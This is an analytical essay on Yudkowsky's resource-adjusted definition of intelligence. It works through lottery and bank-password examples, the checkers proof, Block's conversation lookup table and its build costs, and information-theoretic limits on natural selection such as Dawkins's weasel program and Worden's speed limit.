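Dividing by resources doesn't settle the moon case, because the stranded computer achieves nothing and again scores zero. Yudkowsky's fallback is to compare systems that have equal resources. If the two computers swapped energy supplies, the stranded one would escape instead, so they are equally intelligent. Likewise, the paralysed man would do as well as before if he regained the use of his body. This comparison depends on what a system would do with resources it lacks. Programmers can equalize resources for programs, but nobody can do so for a king and a peasant. IQ tests come closest. As one commenter observed, testers forbid mechanical aids and fix the time, which leaves only the "wealth" they cannot remove, such as education and genes.

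### What a king spends

If one counts only the king's own effort, he looks very efficient, since a single sentence produces a palace. The stone, the masons' labour and the architects' thought must also be counted. One of Yudkowsky's readers described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys an iPhone does not have to be able to design one, because engineers have already done so. On this view, the king's score includes optimization that his architects performed. Authority is harder to count than stone, because the king does not use it up by giving an order. Dividing by the resources he uses up therefore accounts for the materials and labour, but not for the authority that let him command them.

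In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to cooperate. His example of intelligence without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

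Patel's definition does not account for the resources an agent uses. If it did, a ruler's score would fall, because the treasury, the army and the civil service would count as his resources. How far it would fall depends on when measurement starts. A hereditary king has the crown from the beginning, but Stalin was a cobbler's son. If measurement starts when he already controlled the Soviet state, most of what he brought about afterwards is due to the state. If it starts in his youth, taking control of the state is one of his achievements, and he did it starting from modest means. The earlier start better fits Yudkowsky's remark to Legg that how much one can accomplish depends on the resources one starts with. One of Patel's readers made a related point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence may still be important even if charisma, desire for power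 and tolerance of risk matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's definition does not exclude skill at winning people's trust, so a self-made ruler should get some credit for it.

But starting early also gives credit for luck. Many ambitious people try to reach the top, and whoever succeeds will look like someone who achieved something very improbable with little. In a lottery with odds of one in a million, the winner scores about 20 bits for the price of a ticket, which is a very high ratio. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that buying the ticket was a bad bet even for the winner. Another of Yudkowsky's readers proposed averaging the bits over the outcomes expected with the optimizer present, instead of using the one outcome that occurred, which gives the ticket buyer about 0.00002 bits. The average removes the credit for luck, but it requires knowing how often the same person would succeed,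 and a political career provides only one trial.

### The bank password

Another commenter imagined that the village idiot learns the password to an abandoned online bank account holding an enormous sum. He now has vastly more optimization power than Einstein. His social rank and physical strength haven't changed, but he can think of actions that don't occur to Einstein, most of which involve using the account. Yet nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

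Once the idiot has the money, it is an ordinary resource, so counting what he spends removes the advantage it gives him. But counting resources doesn't solve the problem of logging in. Suppose the password consists of ten characters, each drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits. There are about $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ such passwords, so entering the right one scores about 60 bits and takes ten keystrokes. A skilled thief who needed a month to find the password would score the same 60 bits and use far more resources. Dividing by resources therefore ranks the idiot above the thief, which is worse than the tie we get without dividing.

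A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something one can use towards several goals but that, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. A password doesn't fit this definition, because typing it doesn't use it up. To correct the idiot's score, one would have to count what he knows as well as the resources he uses.

Yudkowsky had noted the difficulty of measuring knowledge as a resource, using himself as the example. He asked how much resource he has used if he writes an essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories. Processor cycles can be added up because they are interchangeable, but memories are not interchangeable, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices would give a figure, but he objected that using them only leaves the valuing to somebody else.

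For the password, one could subtract one bit for each bit of the answer that someone gave the idiot. He received 60 bits and hit a 60-bit target, so his net score is zero. This is close to the idea in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* of counting the prior optimization done on a system, since someone had to put exactly the right ten characters into his head. Applied to all knowledge, the same rule would also subtract the physics that Einstein learned from others. That is partly right, because a person who solves a problem without having learned the method has done more than one who has. But Einstein could use his physics on questions his teachers had never asked, so the deduction would be spread over many achievements, while the password opens only one account.

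So knowledge does need to count as a resource, but counting it gives sensible results only over many tasks. Requiring success in many domains can remove some of the idiot's advantage even without counting knowledge, since the password is useless in nearly all of them. It cannot remove all of it, because the money in the account is useful almost everywhere.

### Whether efficiency needs its own place

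Tim Tyler, a frequent critic in these threads, thought the word "efficient" was unnecessary. He argued that any efficiency criterion can go into the function the system optimizes, so the definition only has to mention a range of problems. If some of those problems reward using fewer resources, wasteful systems will do badly on them. He also found that only two of the 71 definitions collected by Legg and Hutter mentioned resources, though more qualify if speed and finite computation count as resources.

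His proposal can score the peasant above the king without dividing by resources. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely designs for a bridge, and 32 of them would stand. If the only goal is a bridge that stands, a king who builds the most expensive of the 32 and a peasant who builds the second cheapest both score 5 bits. If the goal also favors cheaper bridges among those that stand, the king still scores 5 bits, but the peasant scores 9 because only two designs are at least as good as the peasant's.

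Optimization power, though, is measured by the system's own preferences, and a king who doesn't care what resources he uses has only the simpler goal. To get the second result, an examiner has to set the task and make resource use part of it. Resources are then accounted for through the choice of problems, and someone must decide how many of them reward economy and how strongly. Tyler could fairly reply that every measure of breadth needs a list of problems anyway. His version also allows fuel to matter in one problem and time in another. Another commenter pointed out that a greater intelligence may solve several problems together in a way that looks wasteful for each one separately, and a resource penalty on each task would wrongly count against it.

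The commenter who defined resources by their alternative uses also argued that dividing by them is useful only for intermediate goals. A traveller saves on the train fare to have money for something else. Once one considers everything the traveller ultimately wants, nothing else is left to save for, so the commenter concluded that it never makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goals. This is correct about an agent's own reasons for being thrifty, but it doesn't affect comparisons between agents. Even if the king and the peasant each spend everything they have on everything they want, an observer comparing their abilities must still allow for the king having had more.

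Another objection, from one commenter, is that "intelligence" in ordinary English refers to a power, and that power and efficiency are separate quantities in computers, as they are in heat engines. He imagined a supercomputer AI that thinks at a third-grade level and a phone AI that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. People would call the supercomputer AI more intelligent despite its inefficiency, he argued, and he preferred the phrase "powerful generalized optimization". Another commenter worried that dividing by resources might make ants more intelligent than mice, since mice achieve more but have vastly larger brains.

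He is right about usage, but ordinary usage doesn't count the king's crown as intelligence either. It includes the hardware that does the thinking and leaves out a thinker's other resources. We don't mark people down for having large brains. Yudkowsky does divide by processors and memory, which makes sense for comparing designs, because a builder can buy more processors. A builder would want to know how well the phone's program would do on the supercomputer, and the school grades don't show that. Yudkowsky was also proposing what people should mean by the word, and one of his supporters granted that it isn't what they generally mean.

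One could instead use "intelligence" in two senses. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, a forum post by a first-time contributor, distinguishes "intrinsic intelligence", the quality of a system's control, from "effective intelligence", the amount of energy and resources it can actually steer. A person on a desert island has the same intrinsic intelligence as they would have with access to a city, a search engine and factories, but much less effective intelligence. A language model that gains memory, tools and a budget may become far more effective while its intrinsic intelligence stays about the same.

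Yudkowsky calls the second sense optimization power, and he thought it better to measure intelligence by how well one uses one's resources. But he wrote in *Optimization* that the notion of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. An AI that got its power from enormous hardware, as the idiot king gets his from the crown, would be just as dangerous even if it used that hardware inefficiently.

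## Solved checkers and lookup tables: exhaustive search and stored answers

A computer can begin a game with answers that it or another machine worked out years earlier, which gives it an advantage that does not come from thinking during the game. Checkers is the best documented case. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program gets at least a draw against any opponent, playing either colour.

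### How the checkers proof works

The team solved checkers "weakly", meaning that they know the result from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves it. They did not find the result for all of the game's possible positions, of which there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$. Solving checkers "strongly" would require the result for every position that can arise.

The team worked from both ends of the game. The backward search starts with all positions that have one piece on the board, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. It then moves to positions with two pieces. Play from these leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is already stored, or to a repetition, which is a draw. Repeating this process up to ten pieces gave the results of 39 trillion positions. The team compressed these endgame databases into 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte. The databases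 save a great deal of searching. For example, one ten-piece position is a forced win that takes 279 moves, counting both sides.

The forward search builds a tree of moves and replies from the starting position. To guarantee a draw, a player needs only one good move in each position but must have an answer to every move the opponent might make. Black, for example, has seven opening moves. For five of them the team had to analyse only one line of play, because a single good reply by White shows that Black cannot force a win. A managing program stored the tree, chose which positions to examine next and sent each one to a solver. The solver first ran Chinook, the team's tournament program, for about 15 seconds. If Chinook could not prove a result, a second, proof-finding program searched for another 100 seconds. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces soon leave the board and lines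 of play reach positions stored in the databases.

The stored tree has about $10^7$ positions, each representing a search of about $10^7$ more, so the forward search covered roughly $10^{14}$ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with solving checkers by storage alone or by search alone. A database of all $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions would take perhaps $10^{18}$ bytes after excellent compression. A search without databases would examine about $10^{21}$ positions even on very favourable assumptions, ten million times as many as the team searched.

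Yudkowsky brought up the program in October 2008, after a reader argued that an optimizer that climbs a single hill is less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks. He replied ironically that since a program now played provably correct checkers, the game must need no more optimization power than water needs to run downhill. Some readers took this literally, so he clarified that he considered the solver the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the usual starting position, though not the most efficient. He also thought it irrelevant that the program is deterministic.

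He is right about what a player can guarantee, because nobody can guarantee more than a draw. Against a weak opponent, though, the best outcome is a win, and the proof tree may not show how to get one after the opponent makes a losing mistake, because the team did not need that information to establish a draw. A program that is better at punishing mistakes could therefore score more bits against ordinary players. Chinook was already much stronger than any human by 1996, so the proof can't have added much to its results against people.

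### What blind search earns

The checkers team avoided most of the possible work, whereas blind search, which draws at random, avoids none of it. Blind search therefore shows how many bits of optimization a system can achieve with computing effort alone.

For each candidate, consider the share of the baseline probability that belongs to outcomes at least as good. If there are very many outcomes and few ties, a random draw is equally likely to have any share between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ draws has the smallest share, and its average score is

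$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N\right) \approx \log_2 N + 0.83 \text{ bits}.$$

Light bulbs help explain the sum in brackets. Minus the natural logarithm of a random share behaves like the lifetime of a bulb that lasts one year on average and is no more likely to fail when old than when new. The best draw corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest. If $N$ bulbs are burning, the average wait is $1/N$ of a year for the first failure, a further $1/(N-1)$ for the second, and so on up to a full year for the last. Adding these waits gives the sum, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

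| Draws | Average score of the best draw | Bits per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 bits | 1.44 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 bits | about 0.011 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.8 bits | about 0.00002 |

Doubling the number of draws adds about one bit. A single random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, so a small positive score is not evidence of an optimizer. The ratio of bits to draws is highest for a single draw, which is a strange result for a measure of intelligence because it favors guessing once and stopping.

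This agrees with the earlier rule that hitting a target of $b$ bits takes about $2^b$ draws. Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what people mean when they say that a one-in-a-million solution would take "a million random tries". A million is the average number of tries needed. A million draws miss such a target about 37% of the time, but they sometimes find something much better, so the best of them scores slightly above 20 bits on average.

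Exhaustive search tries every candidate in turn and does only a little better than blind search. Because it never repeats a candidate, it finds the single best of $M$ after about $M/2$ tries on average instead of $M$, a saving of one doubling. Unless it can recognise a perfect answer, it must also try the rest to be sure that none is better.

If nobody counts the tries, exhaustive search always gets the highest possible score. Tim Tyler raised this objection with Armstrong in the same thread, and Armstrong replied that a program scores zero if it runs out of time. Tyler largely conceded but said someone has to specify the limits, because exhaustive search for ten minutes and exhaustive search for ten years would otherwise get different scores. Armstrong thought this was a problem only for people who want to score an algorithm in the abstract. He would score a particular system, including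 its code, hardware and power supply.

Deadlines severely limit blind search. A machine that tries a billion candidates per second achieves about 40 bits of optimization in ten minutes and about 59 bits in ten years. But a deadline does not limit work done in advance. The checkers databases took years to compute, and a program can now read a result from them almost instantly.

### A table of every conversation

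A lookup table takes this to its limit by storing an answer for every possible input. Yudkowsky gives a small example in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). A program that multiplies two whole numbers from 1 to 100 can calculate each product on request or store all 10,000 in advance. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce the computing to a minimum.

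In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an enormous table to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He was opposing the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Suppose a judge and a machine type messages to each other for an hour. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite, so programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's side is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. A smaller version stores a tree with a single reply to each possible remark.

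A machine that looks up its replies in a table could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes all the intelligence in its replies to the programmers. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. Block thinks a program with general methods for learning and solving problems would show its own intelligence, whereas a programmer had to think of every joke in the table.

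Block asked whether a machine possesses thought or reason, and set aside how intelligent one person is compared with another. His machine is still relevant to Yudkowsky's definition, which depends on resources as well as behaviour. Two systems that always give the same replies get the same number of bits, but one can be far less intelligent by this definition if it uses more resources. Block would agree that identical behaviour is not enough, but for him the difference lies in the kind of information processing, while for Yudkowsky it lies in the amount of resources.

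*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The conditions the machine needs give this view some support. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noted that the test must have a fixed time limit, and that judges must not compare notes, since the same table governs every conversation. Each stored conversation also ends after an hour, and the machine has no replies beyond that point. A longer or less restricted test could therefore distinguish the machine from a person by its behaviour.

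Yudkowsky calculates that a table of all conversations of twenty remarks, each with ten words from an 850-word vocabulary, would need $850^{200}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{585}$, entries. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the index can leave out the machine's own lines, because the judge's remarks determine them. This would reduce Yudkowsky's table to about $10^{293}$ entries. For a more realistic test, in which the judge can use 10,000 common words and a few invented ones, McDermott estimates about $10^{367}$ possible inputs per remark. He puts a conversation of fifty exchanges at about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes, although fifty factors of $10^{367}$ come to more than $10^{18{,}000}$. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, the units that physicists associate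 with the smallest meaningful distances.

Block suggested that the table might fit in a space the size of a head if matter were infinitely divisible. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber considered how long a test a machine using such a table could pass under actual physics. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he says it could pass a test of no more than a few seconds, given how much information space and time can store and transmit.

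The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the table to examine the claim that machines cannot pass the Turing test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He assumes that two people could realistically exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one concludes that the other is conscious. A table covering every such exchange is finite, so a computer could in principle pass the test. Someone who thinks that machines cannot pass therefore has to argue from resources, claiming that any successful program would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and no prospect of proving it soon.

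He also describes a reply that some philosophers give to thought experiments like Block's. If a compact program could hold the same conversations, explaining how such a small program does it would require abstract concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the reply interesting but does not commit to it as an account of consciousness. It is much less speculative as an account of efficiency, since a program that replaces $10^{293}$ stored answers with a few gigabytes of code can only be that small by exploiting regularities in conversation.

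### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky asks how a lookup table that talks like a human could come to exist. Such a table is extremely improbable among all tables of the same size, so something must have selected it. If someone computed it from a description of a human brain, then the table works like a telephone transmitting a person's speech. If someone generated countless random tables and picked one that sounded human, then whatever did the picking is responsible for its humanlike replies. The essay is about consciousness, but the argument carries over to optimization. The bits of optimization in the table's replies came from the process that filled it, and the lookup only retrieves them.

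Block and Yudkowsky therefore agree about where the intelligence is, but McDermott disagrees with them. He considers two ways to make the table. In one, an immense team of actors improvises every possible conversation in advance. McDermott rules this out because the judge would be talking to the actors. He imagines a single actor answering live, then a team that prepares answers one remark ahead of the judge, then two remarks ahead, and so on until the team has recorded everything. The judge is still talking to actors at every stage, even when there is a delay.

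In McDermott's preferred version, researchers have a computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind instead of actors, and an automatic process transforms the model into a table. Programmers often transform programs to save computing time by using more memory, without changing what the programs do. Any program that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, so all the states and the transitions between them can be written out. McDermott argues that if the original model has beliefs and intentions, the table has them too, and nobody can dismiss its intelligence just because looking something up is simple. He thinks people pay too much attention to the small lookup program and too little to the table.

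If McDermott is right, Block's example does not show what Block wanted it to show. McDermott still expects a computational model of a person to need far fewer parts than the table has entries, even if it had as many parts as the brain has neurons or synapses. The model and the table would give the same replies and score the same number of bits, but the table would need vastly more memory, and building it would require running the model on every possible input. So even if the table thinks, it ranks far below the model on Yudkowsky's definition, as long as its memory or construction counts as a resource.

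### Build cost and running cost

If one counts only the steps of a lookup, the table looks like the most efficient system imaginable. Suppose that building a table takes $10^{14}$ steps, a figure borrowed from the checkers search, and that each lookup takes 10 steps. If people use the table $n$ times, the cost per use is

$$\frac{10^{14}}{n} + 10 \text{ steps}.$$

Suppose also that each answer is worth 20 bits.

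| Number of uses | Cost per use | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{14}$ steps | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| $10^7$ | about $10^7$ steps | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{13}$ | 20 steps | 1 |
| $10^{16}$ | about 10 steps | about 2 |

The lookup table's contents and answers are the same in every row, but the ratio in the last row is ten trillion times the ratio in the first. A person asking one question per second would need more than 300,000 years to use the lookup table $10^{13}$ times, while a program asking a million per second would need about four months. The lookup table's efficiency therefore depends on how many questions its users ask.

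Suppose that the table has $10^8$ entries and that its builders filled each one with a million steps of blind search, enough for about 20 bits. The total is $10^{14}$ steps, as before. Without the table, the same search would take a million steps per answer. The table therefore becomes more efficient than blind search only after about $10^8$ uses, an average of one per entry.

This holds for any table whose builders fill it by running some method once for every possible input. If there are $E$ entries, the method takes $c$ steps and a lookup takes $l$ steps, the table saves effort when

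$$n > \frac{E\,c}{c - l},$$

which is just above $E$ if lookups are much faster than the method. Yudkowsky gives the same advice without the formula: a table makes sense for a function that has few possible inputs and that a program will use often. The table of products from 1 to 100 can pay for itself soon after 10,000 multiplications. The table of conversations never will. A conversation of twenty remarks uses ten of its $10^{293}$ entries, and nobody will ever hold enough conversations to use more than a negligible share of them.

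A lookup table can take less computation to build if filling one entry helps to fill others. The backward search in checkers works this way, since it solves each new position using results already stored. This is one reason Schaeffer and colleagues could build databases of 39 trillion positions, although solving each one separately would have been infeasible.

Yudkowsky says tables also make sense when computing steps are plentiful during preparation and scarce during use, as with many deadlines. A chess player in time trouble, for example, would benefit greatly from an answer prepared the night before. In such cases, counting build steps and running steps equally would misrepresent what the user gains.

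The storage a table needs is harder to spread over many uses than the computation that built it, because the table occupies memory whether or not anyone consults it. If someone consults it ten times a day, each use accounts for a tenth of a day's storage, however many years this goes on. More uses reduce the storage per use only if they come closer together. The checkers team did not have the many tens of terabytes needed to store the whole proof, with every line continued into the databases, so they stored only the top of the tree and accepted more computation during use. When a user reaches the end of a stored line, a solver works out the rest again, at about two minutes per search.

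Which resources to count depends on the reason for comparing. Someone choosing between two finished programs to use tomorrow can ignore the resources used to build them, because those are already spent. A judgement of intelligence should include them. Otherwise, anyone could raise a program's score without limit by doing its work before the test, and a person who knew a bank password, which is a lookup table with one entry, would count as extremely intelligent at logging in. Following Yudkowsky's treatment of Deep Blue and its programmers, one would compare the lookup program with other players and the table's builders with other designers. The program then does very well as a player in its one domain, and its builders are judged on both its answers and the resources used to produce them.

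The resources used to build a system are easy to count in a made-up example but difficult to count for a real one. The 8-piece checkers databases took seven years to compute by 1996, but recomputing them in 2001 took one month because computers had become faster. The time fell by a factor of more than 80, although the number of positions was the same. The solvers examined about 15.1 million positions from the managing program, but the smallest proof needed only 3.3 million of them. A person who repeated the proof now could skip the rest. We can count either all the positions examined or only the necessary ones, which differ by a factor of about 4.6.

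The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that a compact, fast program for human conversation might exist but that finding it might take exponential resources. Unlike Block's table, such a program would look efficient to anyone who examined it, since only its history would show the resources spent finding it. Anyone measuring its efficiency would have to decide where that history begins. The same decision arises with the trial and error of evolution and with skills that a program acquires from training data.

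## Natural selection: broad, powerful and wasteful

Natural selection does well on two of the three parts of Yudkowsky's definition. It has great optimization power, because it produces rabbits, and a random arrangement of atoms would almost never be one. It also works in many domains, having produced both the bee and the beaver, and it acts on any effect of genes, however indirect, that changes how well they spread. Yudkowsky thinks its range is of the same general kind as the human one, though not quite as wide. Yet he calls it the degenerate case of design, with an intelligence of zero.

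Yudkowsky criticizes how natural selection arrives at designs. It can test a mutation only through the lives and deaths of the organisms that carry it, while an engineer can discard most bad designs without building them. He adds that engineers do this by abstracting over the search space, reasoning about whole classes of designs at once rather than imagining each experiment. For example, someone who works out that a beam is too thin for its load has ruled out every bridge that relies on that beam. He cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do some things in an hour that evolution could not do in a billion years. In *Optimization* he concedes that nobody can yet build a butterfly, but says that engineers are catching up fast while using far less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species.

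*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* claims that human engineers would far outdo biology if they had 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, or about $8 \times 10^{26}$ per second. Nobody can test this, but there is a good argument for it. The engineers could use most of the experiments to imitate natural selection, by breeding variants and keeping the best, and use their own ideas wherever those worked better. At worst, they would do roughly as well as selection. This assumes that they could handle so many results, which would mean automating nearly all the work. It also doesn't count the time the engineers' brains took to evolve, which was most of the 3.85 billion years.

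Yudkowsky rejects the objection that evolution must be efficient because it built humans. He calls it sophomoric and says it confuses a process with its product, as if Deep Blue's programmers had to play chess as well as Deep Blue. Humans also pursue their own goals, which differ from spreading genes, and he suggests that evolution may have doomed DNA by producing humans. If so, they are a poor result by the only preference ordering one could attribute to natural selection.

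Sometimes fitness does not even rank the alternatives. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The population may then cycle among the three, and nobody can say which outcomes are at least as good as the present one. He accepts that such a population is not optimizing anything. The definition therefore applies to selection only where fitness ranks the alternatives consistently.

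### Testing the zero on the weasel program

*The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a book by the biologist Richard Dawkins, contains a toy problem on which one can check the zero. Dawkins wrote a program that had to reach a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters including spaces, and each can be any of 26 letters or a space. There are $27^{28}$ such strings, about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$, so reaching the line scores

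$$28 \times \log_2 27 \approx 133 \text{ bits}.$$

The program starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like the target and copies that one in turn. It finishes within several dozen generations. The amount of work is easiest to calculate for a simpler version that changes one randomly chosen character to a random symbol and keeps the change unless the match gets worse. If $k$ characters are wrong, a trial corrects one of them with probability $\frac{k}{28} \times \frac{1}{27}$, so the average wait is $756/k$ trials. About 27 characters are wrong at the start, and adding up the waits gives

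$$756\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{27}\right) \approx 2{,}900 \text{ trials}.$$

| Method | Trials | Bits | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative selection | 2,900 | 133 | about 0.05 |
| Blind search with as many trials | 2,900 | at most about 12 | at most about 0.004 |
| Blind search until it hits the line | $1.2 \times 10^{40}$ | 133 | about $10^{-38}$ |

Selection beats blind search by a factor of more than ten if both get the same number of trials, and by about $4 \times 10^{36}$ if both must reach the line. Both methods score above zero bits per trial in either comparison, because dividing bits by resources gives a positive score to any method that achieves anything.

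The zero makes more sense under an alternative that Yudkowsky raises but doesn't develop, which is to ask how much prior design work a result would take. Natural selection began by accident, and anyone with its resources could match it without any design work, because copying, error and death are enough. On this reading, zero is the bottom of a scale of design work, not a measure of how much selection achieves with the resources it uses.

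The toy problem also shows what abstraction can add. A person who noticed that each character counts separately could test the symbols one position at a time and finish in at most 729 trials. A person who recognised a few words of Shakespeare would need far fewer. Testing one position at a time has only about a fourfold advantage over selection, because the problem is so smooth that nearly any sensible method works.

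Dawkins himself warned that the program is misleading because it judges each string by its likeness to a distant target. Evolution has no long-term goal, and each generation of organisms has to survive and breed as it is. The program gives half credit for half an English sentence, even though half a sentence has no meaning. The target is also stored in the program, so a single instruction to print it would achieve the same 133 bits in one trial, just as someone who already knows a bank password can enter it on the first try.

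In nature, the information comes from the environment. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describes selection as creating correlations between organisms and their surroundings, so that examining organisms can teach us about the place where they live. In *information geometry 8*, the mathematical physicist John Baez similarly compares a species to a scientist who can gain information only by making guesses that might be wrong. The weasel program shows that keeping small improvements is powerful, but population genetics is needed to estimate how much information real populations gain this way and what resources that takes.

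### How fast selection can gain information

In 1995 Robert Worden derived an upper limit, which he restated in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He counts information expressed in the phenotype, meaning the observable body and behaviour, across a whole species. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half brown, while all members of another have blue eyes, the second species has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds a bit. The cost is the surplus offspring that die or fail to breed. If each pair has $N$ offspring, of which two on average go on to breed, the species gains at most about

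$$\log_2(N/2) \text{ bits per generation}.$$

In the simplest case, without sex or mutation, selection can multiply a type's share of the population by at most $N/2$ in one generation, where $N$ is the number of offspring per pair. A type that starts with a share $p$ gains $\log_2(1/p)$ bits by taking over, so the takeover needs at least $\log_2(1/p)/\log_2(N/2)$ generations. Four offspring per pair allow at most one bit per generation, and sixteen allow three. Worden expects real rates to be much lower. In his example, a new sense organ requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for the right mutations.

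Yudkowsky relied on such a limit in a 2007 post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death (or failure to breed), however mild its effect, because a milder one spreads to more carriers before selection removes it. With one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per hundred million DNA bases, selection could then maintain only about $10^8$ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to check this, but its results didn't match. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount of information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would let the whole human genome be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation, though he still thought about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary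 biology* (2011) gives a theoretical result that agrees with Wei Dai's. If $\mu$ is the mutation rate at each position, asexual populations can maintain about $1/\mu$ positions, and sexual ones up to $1/\mu^2$.

The physicist David MacKay had found a similar gap in how fast populations gain information. In his 1999 model, a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives, so one individual dies for each survivor. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex and about $\sqrt{G}$ bits with it. Parents with different sets of good bits have children who differ widely in how many they inherit, so each round of selection has new variation to act on, whereas a population of clones soon runs out of it.

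MacKay and Yudkowsky measure bits differently. If a genome has $10^8$ positions and half of them are good at the start, keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 4,000 good positions, which MacKay counts as 4,000 bits. Yudkowsky's measure, optimization power, rises by only about 1.2 bits, because 21% of random genomes are at least as good as the new average, compared with 50% before. The two counts become closer later, when random genomes of equal quality are rare. Once three quarters of the positions are good, a generation adds about 3,500 good positions and about 5,500 bits of optimization power. Sex therefore helps by either measure, though the gain in optimization power is small at first.

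Worden rejects MacKay's model because it adds up the effects of separate genes. A protein folds as a whole, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is often closer to a product than a sum. He also objects that MacKay counts good and bad positions in the genome, which no observer could tell apart, instead of something biologists can measure in an organism. He is right about proteins and enzymes, but genetic studies have found that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and a sum is a reasonable approximation for those traits. Each result may describe some traits well.

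Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They compare the probabilities of a population's possible genetic make-ups with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a natural choice of baseline, since mutation and chance still operate and only the optimizer is missing. Their cost is variation in fitness. If $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$ and $w_g$ its fitness relative to the average, the cost of one generation is

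$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

When the better half of a population produces all the offspring, $w_g$ is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and $C$ is 1 bit. The information gained per generation is at most $kN\langle C\rangle$, where $N$ is now the population size and $\langle C\rangle$ is the expected cost. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual populations in which selection acts on both parents.

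The factor $N$ makes this bound far looser than the earlier ones, but a population gets near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one member of an asexual population of 100 carries a useful mutation. If it alone reproduces, the mutation takes over at once. The cost and the gain are both $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so selection gains one bit per bit of cost. Selection that only slightly improves the mutation's chances can gain up to 100 bits per bit of cost. Strong selection wastes most of its cost on speeding up the takeover, which adds nothing to the final result. According to Hledík and colleagues, this is why earlier models, which left out chance, gave much tighter limits.

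By these definitions, a DNA position that selection fixes to one of four bases carries two bits, so 74 fixed positions carry 148. Blind search with all of Yudkowsky's $10^{44}$ experiments would produce only about 147 bits. Many positions in a gene can vary without harm, but genes are usually much longer than 74 bases, so real selection clearly outperforms even a blind search of that size.

### Selection that improves its own search

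A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts objected that although simple mutation and selection may be slow and blind, most evolution is no longer so simple. Evolution has produced better ways of searching, which biologists study as evolvability. The reader's examples included sexual reproduction, transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome) and mutation rates that respond to stress. He considered this a way of learning how to learn, and a very alien form of intelligence.

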